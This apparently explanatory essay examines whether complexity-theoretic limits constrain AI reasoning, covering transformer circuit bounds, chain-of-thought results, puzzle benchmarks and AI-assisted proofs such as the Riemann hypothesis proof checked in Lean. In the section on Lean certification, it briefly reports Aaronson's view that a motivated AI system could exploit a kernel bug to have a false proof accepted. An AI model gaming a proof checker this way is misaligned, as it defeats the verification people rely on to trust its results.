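Experts leave many records of their reasoning steps in worked solutions, textbooks and computer code. In the Ingenia proof, by contrast, each behaviour is a single bit with no intermediate steps. The human record is still incomplete, because published proofs omit failed attempts and much of the thinking behind the successful one.

### Which structure networks can use

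Neural networks can learn some functions in steps, with each part they learn making the next easier to detect. For example, a network can learn a parity of ten inputs much faster if the function also contains a parity of one of those inputs, a parity of two, and so on up to ten. Emmanuel Abbe, Enric Boix-Adserà and Theodor Misiakiewicz studied networks learning functions that depend on only a few of their n inputs. They call the largest number of new inputs a network must discover at once the *leap*. In 2023 they conjectured that training time grows as n to the power of the leap, or as n² if the leap is one. With 1,000 inputs, a parity of ten inputs alone would take about 10³⁰ steps, compared with about a million when all the smaller parities are present. They proved a version of the conjecture for two-layer networks under some technical assumptions.

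The architecture can also supply structure. A convolutional network uses the same small detectors everywhere in an image, which suits photographs because an edge looks much the same wherever it appears. In 2023, Zihao Wang and Lei Wu proved that, for a simple task with d inputs, the number of examples a convolutional network needs grows only about as (log d)². Without shared detectors the number grows about as d, and for a fully connected network it grows at least as d². For 10,000 inputs, ignoring constants, the convolutional network needs fewer than 200 examples and the fully connected network needs at least 100 million.

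Much natural data is also hierarchical. Sentences, for example, are made of phrases, and phrases of words. Francesco Cagnetta, Matthieu Wyart and colleagues imitated this structure in 2024 with an artificial language. Each label expands into a pair of symbols, each of those expands into another pair, and so on, with several interchangeable expansions at every level. With eight labels, eight expansions per symbol and five levels, there are about 8 × 10²⁸ possible inputs. By the researchers' formula, a deep network needs to train on about 262,000 of them. Interchangeable expansions have the same statistical relation to the label, so the network can group them and repeat this at each higher level.

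Networks may also favour simple functions. There are 2¹²⁸ yes-or-no functions of seven bits, most of them with no pattern, but a network with random weights computes a simple one surprisingly often. Chris Mingard, Ard Louis and colleagues argued in 2025 that this preference offsets the far greater number of complicated functions. Gradient descent also tends to learn simpler functions first. Guerzhoy therefore thinks that comparing language models to n-gram models is reasonable early in training but less so with more training and data.

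All of these explanations come from toy problems, and nobody has shown that expert reasoning has the kind of structure they require. Guerzhoy, citing David Hume, considers whether learning from experience works to be a contingent fact about our universe. Someone who thinks machines can't learn to reason like experts therefore needs evidence about the world and the tasks in it, which a theorem about arbitrary distributions doesn't provide. He also says he hasn't proved that learning human behaviour is tractable.

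Some evidence favours the sceptic. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) argues that general intelligence requires *exact* learning, which means getting every case right. It describes experiments from 2024 in which researchers trained transformers to add or multiply long numbers. Even with simplified tasks and special adjustments, the networks never became perfectly accurate on numbers longer than those in their training data. Random examples are a poor way to correct rare errors, because a mistake that affects one sum in 10²⁰ will practically never appear among them.

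People who know how to add can also easily get a fifty-digit sum wrong, but they know a method that works for numbers of any length and can use it to check their answer. The arithmetic experiments show that a network may fail to learn this method from example sums, even though it is taught in primary school and takes only a few lines of code. A system that has learned to write and run that code can add any numbers that fit in memory, even if its network can't do so unaided.

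## What a transformer can compute with and without written-out steps

Better data can remove a limit on learning, but other theorems hold for every setting of a network's weights. Most of them concern the *transformer*, and sceptics use them to argue that language models cannot represent what expert reasoning requires. How much these theorems rule out depends mainly on whether the model may write down intermediate steps before it answers.

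### One pass through the network

A language model receives text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and sends the lists through a fixed stack of perhaps 100 layers. In each layer, attention gives every position a weighted average of the information at earlier positions, and then the same small calculation transforms the result at every position. After the last layer, the numbers at the final position give a probability for each possible next token. The system picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

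Each layer of a transformer processes all positions at the same time, so a longer text makes the computation wider but no deeper. In a model with 100 layers, information passes through those 100 layers before the next token comes out, whether the text has 1,000 tokens or a million. To finish a calculation of 1,000 steps before the next token, when each step depends on the result of the one before, the model has to fit it into those 100 layers.

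William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal worked out what this implies in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022). They assume that each number inside the network takes up a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the number of tokens. With a constant of one, that is 20 bits for a million tokens. They replace the network with a circuit of *threshold gates*, each of which adds up its inputs, possibly with weights, and outputs 1 if the total reaches a fixed value. Attention is hard to convert because one position may have to average information from n others. Adding n numbers in pairs takes about log n rounds, but threshold gates can do it in a constant number of rounds, however large n is. A network with d layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2s)d, where s is the depth needed to add n numbers. If s is 5, then 100 layers give a depth of 1,903 for texts of any length.

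The class of problems that such circuits can solve is TC⁰. A problem belongs to TC⁰ if threshold circuits of some fixed depth can solve it at every input size, using a number of gates that grows only polynomially with that size. Despite the fixed depth, the class is fairly broad. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) notes that it includes sorting, as well as multiplying and dividing whole numbers of any length.

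Merrill and Sabharwal later tightened the result in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022). A transformer uses the same weights for every length of text, so one simple procedure generates all its circuits. Any yes-or-no question that a single pass can answer can therefore be written as a sentence of first-order logic with an added majority quantifier, which expresses statements like "more than half of the positions contain an a".

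### Five cups

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row and someone reads out a list of swaps. Swapping positions 1 and 2 turns ABCDE into BACDE. Swapping 2 and 3 then gives BCADE, swapping 1 and 5 gives ECADB, and swapping 3 and 4 gives ECDAB. The problem is to find the order of the cups after n swaps.

David Barrington proved in the 1980s that this problem is as hard as any in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of ordinary two-input gates can solve in depth proportional to log n. Most theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹. If they are right, any transformer that has to answer in a single pass will fail on some long enough list of swaps. The same problem with four cups, however, is in TC⁰.

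Other problems are probably further beyond what a single pass can compute. One is to decide whether a path connects two points in a network. Another is to work out what follows from rules of the form "if a and b, then c", where the conclusion of one rule may be a condition of another. The second is among the hardest problems in P, so a single pass can't solve it in general unless TC⁰ equals P. Similar chains of dependence occur in ordinary applications. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) studies how to infer what a student has mastered when skills form a deep tree of prerequisites, and leaves open whether TC⁰ circuits can do it.

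The restriction is milder than it sounds at the input lengths people use. A transformer can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. Twenty rounds cover 2²⁰ swaps, or about a million, and a transformer with 100 layers could use five layers for each round. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2025 that transformers whose depth grows in proportion to log n can solve the cup problem and determine whether two points in a graph are connected. However, no theorem guarantees that training will find such a solution.

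### Whether TC⁰ is smaller than P

As of early December 2026, nobody had proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P, or even smaller than NC¹. In slides from April 2026, Chen, Tal and Wang (2026) list a much weaker statement as a big open problem, namely that small threshold circuits, designed separately for each input size, can't solve every problem in NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a program can check in exponential time. Slightly more is known about transformers, because a single procedure generates their circuits for every input size. For instance, a single pass can't decide who wins at n × n chess, but neither can any polynomial-time program, so this isn't a special weakness of transformers.

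The many AI-written proofs of autumn 2026 dealt with related problems but did not answer this question. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection on Fortnow's website, lists 40 groups of OpenAI results in theoretical computer science as of 7 October, and none of the titles claims a separation of TC⁰ from a larger class.

The proof of VP ≠ VNP in November doesn't show that TC⁰ differs from P, since it covers only algebraic circuits. Fortnow points out on the blog Computational Complexity that trying random inputs is an easy way to test whether an algebraic circuit computes anything other than zero, but the same question about ordinary circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates is NP-complete. Even if the corresponding statement for ordinary circuits were true, it would only show that shallow circuits can't count the solutions to NP problems, and TC⁰ could still equal P.

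Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026), relaying a New Scientist report, describes a third, more surprising result, a theorem that outside researchers noticed in OpenAI's paper on matrix multiplication. The number of logic gates a circuit needs to check whether all the items in a list are different grows faster than the list. Theorists had sought such a bound for decades, and Ryan Williams said they had regarded the question as essentially a black hole since the early 1970s. But threshold circuits can compare all pairs of items in a list of length n at once, using about n² comparisons and very little depth. The problem is therefore inside TC⁰, and a lower bound for it can't show that any other problem is outside TC⁰.

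A similar bound for the cup problem would be enough. Suppose circuits of some fixed depth could combine m rearrangements of the cups using m³ gates. Combining a million rearrangements directly would then take 10¹⁸ gates. But they could be divided into 10,000 blocks of 100, with 10⁶ gates for each block. The 10,000 results could be combined in blocks of 100 in the same way, and then the remaining 100 results. The total is just over 10¹⁰ gates, at three times the depth. With smaller blocks, the total can be made as close to linear as desired. Eric Allender and Michal Koucký used this idea in 2010 to show that a modest lower bound, such as n^1.01 at every fixed depth, would prove that the cup problem is outside TC⁰.

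Aaronson wrote on 25 November that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Such a proof would not settle whether TC⁰ equals P.

### Looking things up in sequence

Some limits on transformers need no unproven assumption, because they rely on a restriction on how much information the network can move from one position to another. Binghui Peng, Srini Narayanan and Christos Papadimitriou proved the best-known one in 2024. Suppose a text lists the manager of each of n employees and the office of each of n managers, and then asks which office Ada's manager works in. A one-layer network selects what to retrieve from the list of offices before it has identified Ada's manager, so what it retrieves must be enough to answer the question for any manager.

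Describing arbitrary offices for n employees takes about n·log₂ n bits. If the layer has H attention heads, and each returns d numbers and a total weight with p bits of precision, it retrieves H(d + 1)p bits. With 96 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, that is 198,144 bits. This is too few for a company with more than about 14,400 employees, so the layer must get some questions about such a company wrong.

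With another layer, the network can find the manager first and the office second. Lijie Chen, Peng and Hongxun Wu showed later in 2024 that the difficulty returns with longer chains. For any fixed L, they constructed a sequence of L lookups that an L-layer transformer can complete only if its width grows as some power of n, while a transformer with L + 1 layers needs exponentially less width. That power shrinks exponentially as L increases, so for a network with 100 layers the theorem requires almost no extra width at any realistic length. The theorem proves that depth matters but gives no useful estimate of what a particular large model can't do.

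### Writing the steps down

The cup problem becomes easy if the network can write the new row of cups after each swap, because it then needs only the latest row and the next swap. To get from BCADE to ECADB, it exchanges the first and last letters, which is no more work at step 4,000 than at step 3. Following n swaps takes 5n tokens and no extra layers. Steps written out this way are called a *chain of thought*.

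Zhiyuan Li and colleagues turned this into a general theorem in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024). The gates in any circuit of two-input gates can be ordered so that each uses only the circuit's inputs and earlier results. A transformer can write each gate's value in that order as one token, looking back for the two values it needs. With T written steps, a transformer of constant depth can therefore evaluate any circuit of T gates. The researchers also tested small transformers on composing rearrangements. Writing out the partial compositions greatly improved accuracy, especially in networks with few layers.

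In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal prove that transformers with polynomially many steps decide exactly the problems in P. They can decide only problems in P because a polynomial number of passes, each taking polynomial time, takes polynomial time in total. They can decide every problem in P because a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each token records the machine's state, the symbol it writes and which way it moves along its tape. To find what the current square of the tape contains, the transformer looks back to the last time the machine was there. With no limit on the number of steps, transformers can simulate any Turing machine, as the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains.

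The transformer therefore gives weak support to premise 3 of the sceptical argument, that the hardness result binds any AI system. The architecture has a special limit only when it must answer without writing out steps. Otherwise it faces the same limits as every other computer, including any that follow from P ≠ NP. Human experts also work on paper, so a fair comparison should let the model write out its steps.

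These theorems show that suitable weights exist. They don't show that training will find them, though the results about learning parity from written steps are encouraging. A polynomial number of steps can also be too many to be practical. For a text of 10,000 tokens, n² steps come to 100 million tokens, which would take more than 11 days to generate at 100 tokens a second.

### How many steps are needed

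Simulation time gives a lower bound on the number of steps a transformer must write. A transformer computes each new token from all the earlier ones, so an ordinary computer can simulate t steps on an input of length n in roughly (n + t)² time. If a problem needs n⁶ time, a transformer must therefore write at least about n³ steps. With only about n steps, a transformer can recognise at most what a machine with memory proportional to n can, according to Merrill and Sabharwal.

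In 2025 Alireza Amiri, Michael Hahn and colleagues proved more specific bounds. For parity, multiplication, finding a median and finding paths in a network, the number of steps has to grow at least about as fast as the length of the input. In February 2026 Kiran Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft found the same for path-finding and for deciding whether a string contains more 1s than 0s. They also tested leading reasoning models, and the models' token use grew roughly in line with the length of the input. The models began to fail when the researchers cut the token budget.

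These results can hold even for counting 1s and 0s, which a single threshold gate can do, because the 2025 and 2026 papers use more restrictive models of transformers than Merrill and Sabharwal do. In the 2025 paper, each attention head reads only one position and can't take an average. The 2026 paper limits how many bits can pass from one part of the text to the rest. Real networks do average, but often imprecisely over long texts, and the experiments suggest that for some tasks the more restrictive models are closer to how trained systems behave. In any case, a linear number of steps is practical. A problem that fills 20 pages would need tens of thousands of tokens of working, which reasoning models already write.

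### "Hallucination Stations"

*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025), which received press coverage in January 2026, reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. It argues that language models, and the agents built from them, can't carry out tasks beyond a certain complexity or verify that someone else has done them correctly. Vishal Sikka used to run the software company Infosys, and his co-author Varin Sikka was at Stanford.

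They argue that a model does a fixed amount of work for each token, roughly proportional to the square of the prompt's length. The time hierarchy theorem, proved in 1965, shows that for any such limit, some tasks need more time. A prompt can describe such a task in a few words. If the task takes about n³ steps, where n is less than the length of the prompt, the model has to answer before it could have finished the task, so they conclude that the answer will be wrong.

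The bound on a single token is sound, but models write many tokens. If each pass does N² work, then N passes do N³, so a model that writes a thousand tokens about a thousand-token problem does cubic work. Polynomially many tokens are enough to solve every problem in P, including those that take n¹⁰ steps. The whole answer is limited only if the number of tokens is fixed in advance, and anyone with limited time faces the same kind of limit.

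Cubic cost is also a strange place to put the boundary. Multiplying two n × n matrices by the textbook method takes about n³ steps, but the prompt must contain their 2n² entries. The square of the prompt's length is therefore about 4n⁴, which is more than the n³ steps the task requires. Matrix multiplication is also in TC⁰, so a single pass is deep enough to compute each entry of the answer.

Checking an answer can take much less computation than producing it. Suppose someone claims that C is the product of two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices A and B. Recomputing the product takes 10⁹ multiplications. Rūsiņš Freivalds pointed out in the 1970s that one can instead choose a random list x of 1,000 zeros and ones, multiply B by x and then A by the result, and compare this with C times x. That takes about three million multiplications. If C is wrong, each test detects the error with probability at least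 one half, so 20 tests miss it less than once in a million times and take about 6% as many multiplications as recomputing the product.

Sikka and Sikka are right about some tasks. There may be no short proof that a given tour of 100 towns is the shortest possible, and a language model that immediately answers whether it is would be guessing. A human consultant would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the question itself. Either could run a specialised program, which for 100 towns would usually find the shortest tour and prove that it is the shortest within seconds.

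Tools like this move the computation outside the network. A model can write a ten-line program in a few hundred tokens, and the program can run for a week. Vishal Sikka conceded to Wired in January 2026 that although a pure language model has the limitation, engineers can build components around it that overcome it. The remaining claim covers only language models that work alone and answer quickly, so it is narrower than the paper's claim about agents. An agent may still write the wrong program or misread its output, but no theorem in the paper establishes how often this happens.

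### Multiplication by hand

Researchers have tested the limits by giving models longer and longer versions of the same task. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues asked GPT-4 to multiply whole numbers. It was right 59% of the time when both numbers had three digits and 4% of the time when both had four. The researchers concluded that transformers solve such tasks by matching pieces of calculations seen in training, without learning the general procedure.

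That was a reasonable description of the models of 2023, but the architecture wasn't the obstacle, because multiplication is in TC⁰. In 2024 Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber trained GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer network from 2019, on products with all the working written out, then removed the steps a few at a time during training. By the end the network could multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy while writing only the answer. With ordinary training, the same network couldn't get beyond four digits.

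### The Tower of Hanoi

The most widely discussed experiment of this kind is *The Illusion of Thinking*, which Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published in June 2025. They tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a pile of disks on one of them. The player moves the pile to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 moves and ten take 1,023.

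The models did well with a few disks, but their accuracy then collapsed to zero or near zero by ten disks. Shortly before the collapse, they started to write out less reasoning, although they had plenty of their token budget left. Including the solution method in the prompt made little difference. The researchers took these results as evidence of a basic limit on how far such reasoning can scale.

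Two objections came quickly, most visibly in a short reply that Alex Lawsen wrote, partly as a joke, with Claude Opus as co-author. The first is that some answers are too long for the token limit. A move takes about ten tokens to write, so 13 disks need about 82,000 tokens, and the Apple team allowed 64,000. A model would fail at that size even if it could compute every move. But ten disks need only about 10,000 tokens, so the limit doesn't explain the failures there.

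The other objection, that some of the puzzles were unsolvable, is harder to answer. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under certain restrictions. With a boat for three, six or more pairs cannot cross, but the original study included such cases and counted them as failures. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiments later in 2025. When they used only solvable cases, the models managed crossings with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, however, models still had trouble at around eight disks, even when the team split the work into smaller stages.

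Lawsen also reported that models succeeded with 15 disks when he let them write a program that prints the moves. This program is in countless textbooks, which is a fair objection to the result, but the puzzle was never a good test of working out something new. If the disks are numbered from the smallest up, the disk to move is one more than the number of zeros at the end of the move's number in binary. Move 12 is 1100, so it moves disk 3. Each move is easy to find, and the only difficulty is making all 1,023 moves of the 10-disk puzzle without a mistake. A model that gets each move right with a probability of 99.9% will do this only 36% of the time if errors are independent. At 99.99%, it will do so 90% of the time. A small improvement in reliability can therefore make it look as if a fundamental limit has suddenly disappeared.

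In September 2025, Akshit Sinha and colleagues measured how many steps models could carry out when given a complete plan, so that the models only had to look up numbers and keep a running total. GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in one go. Models also made more mistakes when the text already contained earlier ones, so assuming that errors are independent overestimates how often long chains succeed.

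One remedy is to have each copy of a model do only a little of the work. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used this approach to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. For each move, their system used fresh copies of a small language model, which received only the current position and what they needed to choose the next move. The copies voted, and the system accepted a move once it led by enough votes. If each copy is right 99% of the time and all the wrong votes agree, requiring a lead of four votes reduces the error rate to about one in 96 million moves. A run of a million moves then has about a 99% chance of containing no errors. People had to divide the task into single moves and supply the strategy, which is much harder to do for a research problem.

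## What AI systems have done in mathematics and science

The theorems about transformers allow for systems that reason well over many written steps, but they don't show that training produces them. The direct evidence comes from contests, benchmarks and, since May 2026, well-known problems that mathematicians had failed to solve.

### Contests and benchmarks

At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems. The contest's coordinators graded its answers at 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI announced the same score for an unreleased model, but it had recruited its own graders, three former medallists. Harmonic also reported five solutions, written in Lean. The organisers choose problems that gifted teenagers can solve in a few hours, so these results are weak evidence about the ability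 of AI systems to do research.

Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI, is closer to research. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, and then solved the only problem that no AI system had yet solved. The score is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI paid for the original benchmark and had access to nearly all of its questions, and because only the final answer is marked, so a system can score without a valid proof. Human experts also had trouble with the problems. In June 2026 Epoch addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

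### Open problems

An AI system can't have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, this was the first somewhat famous problem solved by a language model. Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A 10 × 10 grid with unit spacing has 180 such pairs. Shrinking the grid until a chess knight's move has length 1 raises the number to 288. Erdős conjectured that for large n no arrangement has many more such pairs than a well-scaled grid, but the model found arrangements that do.

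In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds becoming infinite, even if the flow starts out smooth. According to OpenAI, they can when an outside force acts on the fluid. The company published a Lean version of its solution with the announcement. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* gives a reported cost of $15 million for 10,000 AI systems working in parallel, or $1,500 each.

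People had already done much of the groundwork. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recounts that hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted about progress that he and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician, had made on a research programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result than OpenAI's.

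OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once in October, all by an unreleased model. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, examines the Lean code that came with about 290 of them. In about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary, which Buzzard still considers impressive. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code.

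### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these frequencies predicts the number of primes below any n. For n = 10¹² the prediction is about 37,607,950,000 and the true count is 37,607,912,018, a difference of about 38,000. If the hypothesis is true, the error never gets much larger than √n, which here is a million.

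The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose inputs are complex numbers. Riemann conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function is zero only at inputs with real part ½. Mathematicians knew that the real parts of the remaining zeros lie between 0 and 1, but for more than a century nobody could show that they all stay below some fixed number smaller than 1. An OpenAI preprint dated 30 September 2026 showed this with a bound of 7/8. A November paper, *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using ℚ[i]* (2026), obtains the weaker bound 599/600 and cites the preprints OpenAI released in October.

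Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. According to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026), he had worked with an internal version of Claude from 6 October to 16 November. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for a larger family of functions. Anthropic describes an earlier, failed attempt by Claude that produced a different result about the zeta function as a by-product. Claude wrote up that result and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

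In an announcement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, Alpöge says he planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the analogous situation in number theory. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me". His example concerns an older proof of a related theorem, which relies on multiplicity, meaning that a function vanishes several times at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, so Alpöge and Claude used chains of a construction called a theta lift instead. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested chains of √X links, which Alpöge thought would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". If X is 10¹², such a chain has a million links.

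Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), explains how the parts fit together. The hard part puts an upper limit on certain weighted sums over the primes. The limit holds throughout windows from Y to Y^1.5, for arbitrarily large Y; if Y is 10,000, the window ends at a million. The next part shows that no such limit could hold if the zeta function had a zero with real part above ½. A symmetry of the function pairs zeros on either side of ½, so none can have a real part below ½ either.

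### Who has checked it, and who understands it

The original proof is about 17.4 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative certified both the statement and the proof on 21 November. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records a separate check at the University of Waterloo. Every file compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second checker, written independently of Lean's own, found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and lemmas that the theorems rest on. Andrew Sutherland of MIT documented a rebuild of the proof on an isolated machine, which matched the original in all 61.5 billion bytes.

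On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. It passed six checkers the next day. The first proof was therefore enormously padded, even more than Aryal found OpenAI's proofs to be. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge said on 23 November that he had been joking when he said a written-out version would fill 250,000 pages, a figure many news reports repeated.

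Mathematicians have taken longer to understand the proof. Shortly after the announcement, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understood it yet. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with help from three AI systems, and it was still incomplete on 22 November. The guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other statements but proves none of them outright. Two longer expositions, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, also relied heavily on AI. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, neither had received a full independent review by people.

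On 2 December Olga Holtz of Berkeley published *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, a six-page account of the central mechanism. It builds on Rubinstein's guide and Sernau's shorter proof. The account is an outline, far from a proof that specialists can follow line by line, but it appeared within two weeks of the announcement. Aaronson had expected mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

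Formal recognition will take longer still. The Clay Institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance among mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Alessandro Maria Masullo has a rival draft of more than 900 pages, written without AI, but he says it is far from ready.

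### What a Lean check certifies

Very long proofs are hard for referees to check. When Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, in 1998, twelve referees spent four years on it and ended up 99% certain it was correct (Xataka, *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta*). Hales then led a project to check the proof by computer. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that this took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that an AI system had translated a proof of Fermat's last theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

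People who rely on Lean have to trust its *kernel*, a small program that checks every step against the axioms. The kernel has had bugs, and Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, says that some allowed proofs of 0 = 1. He thinks a sufficiently motivated AI system could exploit such a bug, but he saw no sign of that here. When he wrote, on 20 November, nobody had needed to retract an AI result that came with a Lean certificate.

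Independent checkers reduce the risk further. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect argument.

A more common worry, as with the disproofs of ETH, is that the theorem may be stated incorrectly. Xena gives the example of someone who tries to state Fermat's last theorem by writing that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the statement is false when a, b and c are all 0. This mistake does little harm, because Lean would reject every attempted proof. A mistake is dangerous when it makes a statement easier to prove than intended, as a careless definition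 of a "step" could do in a theorem about running time.

For the Riemann hypothesis this is a minor concern, because the definition fits on one line and was already in mathlib before Alpöge started. But a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-written library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

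Lean also can't determine whether a theorem is interesting, or explain it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying of the Riemann proof, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Terence Tao of UCLA has argued that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to prove something and more for digesting proofs, which includes finding a result's "right proof rather than its first proof".

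### Why cheap checking helps so much

Suppose a system finds a correct proof once in a thousand attempts. It is useful if a reliable checker can test each attempt in one second, because checking all thousand takes about 17 minutes and the user only has to look at the one that passes. The same system is nearly worthless if the checker is a referee who wrongly accepts 5% of bad proofs, since about 50 of them will pass along with the correct one.

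Checking intermediate steps helps more when the argument is long. Suppose a proof needs 100 lemmas, and the system gets each one right one time in ten. If it can check each lemma before moving on, it needs about 1,000 attempts at individual lemmas on average to finish the proof. If it can check only the finished proof, each attempt at the whole proof has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of getting every lemma right.

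This explains how systems that make frequent mistakes can produce reliable mathematics, and it doesn't require P = NP. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador goes further and compares Claude's approach to the brute-force search Deep Blue used to beat Kasparov. He says he is not a mathematician and that software generated his analysis. The comparison also leaves out most of what needs explaining, because a successful prover must be very good at choosing what to try. Alpöge's account credits Claude with this skill. Search on the scale of 10,000 systems probably helped OpenAI with Navier–Stokes, but it can't have worked without good guesses.

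### Failures and disputed results

Company announcements list successes and usually omit the number of attempts. In September 2026, Epoch reported a test with a known number of attempts. AI systems working within a fixed budget solved two of 68 open problems (3%) in its FrontierMath Erdős set. At that rate, 722 results would take about 24,500 attempts. OpenAI used a different model and presumably a different budget, so this figure is not an estimate of how many attempts it made, but a long list of theorems is compatible with a very high failure rate. It is also compatible with expert-level ability, since mathematicians had solved none of the 68 problems.

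In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on work whose quality no program can check. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering on their own, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. There were only two cases, and the judges were comparing the agents' answers with their own, but the results are consistent with these systems doing best where a program can mark each attempt. An agent can run code to see whether it works, but it has no such test for whether an experiment answers an interesting question.

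Anthropic said on 23 September that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude's contribution may be small even if the enzymes are real. Similar disputes could arise in mathematics, but a proof checked in Lean can at least establish that a theorem is true, and there is no equivalent check for what an enzyme does in a cell.

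Search by trial and error is also much slower when each test is a laboratory experiment. If one test in a thousand succeeds and each takes three months, a thousand tests in sequence take 250 years. A hundred laboratories working in parallel would need two and a half years and a great deal of money. To be as useful in such a field as in mathematics, an AI system therefore has to guess much better or have a stock of past results to learn from, as AlphaFold had. Slow experiments remove the advantage a machine gets from testing a vast number of wrong guesses quickly, but they don't show that it must do worse than human scientists, who face the same delays.

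### From mathematics to other kinds of expertise

An argument that AI systems cannot do something is wrong if one has already done it. So any reading of complexity theory that implies no AI system can find proofs that generations of number theorists missed has a false premise.

A sceptic might point out that Alpöge chose the direction, so the Riemann proof shows only what a person and a machine can do together. That is fair, but it replaces a claim about reasoning with a claim about choosing directions, and none of the hardness theorems distinguishes between the two. The sceptic could also cite van Rooij and Guest's allowance for "well-circumscribed tasks". That allowance would now have to cover the most famous open problem in mathematics, which leaves little of the original claim as it applies to mathematicians, though it could still be right about other kinds of thinking.

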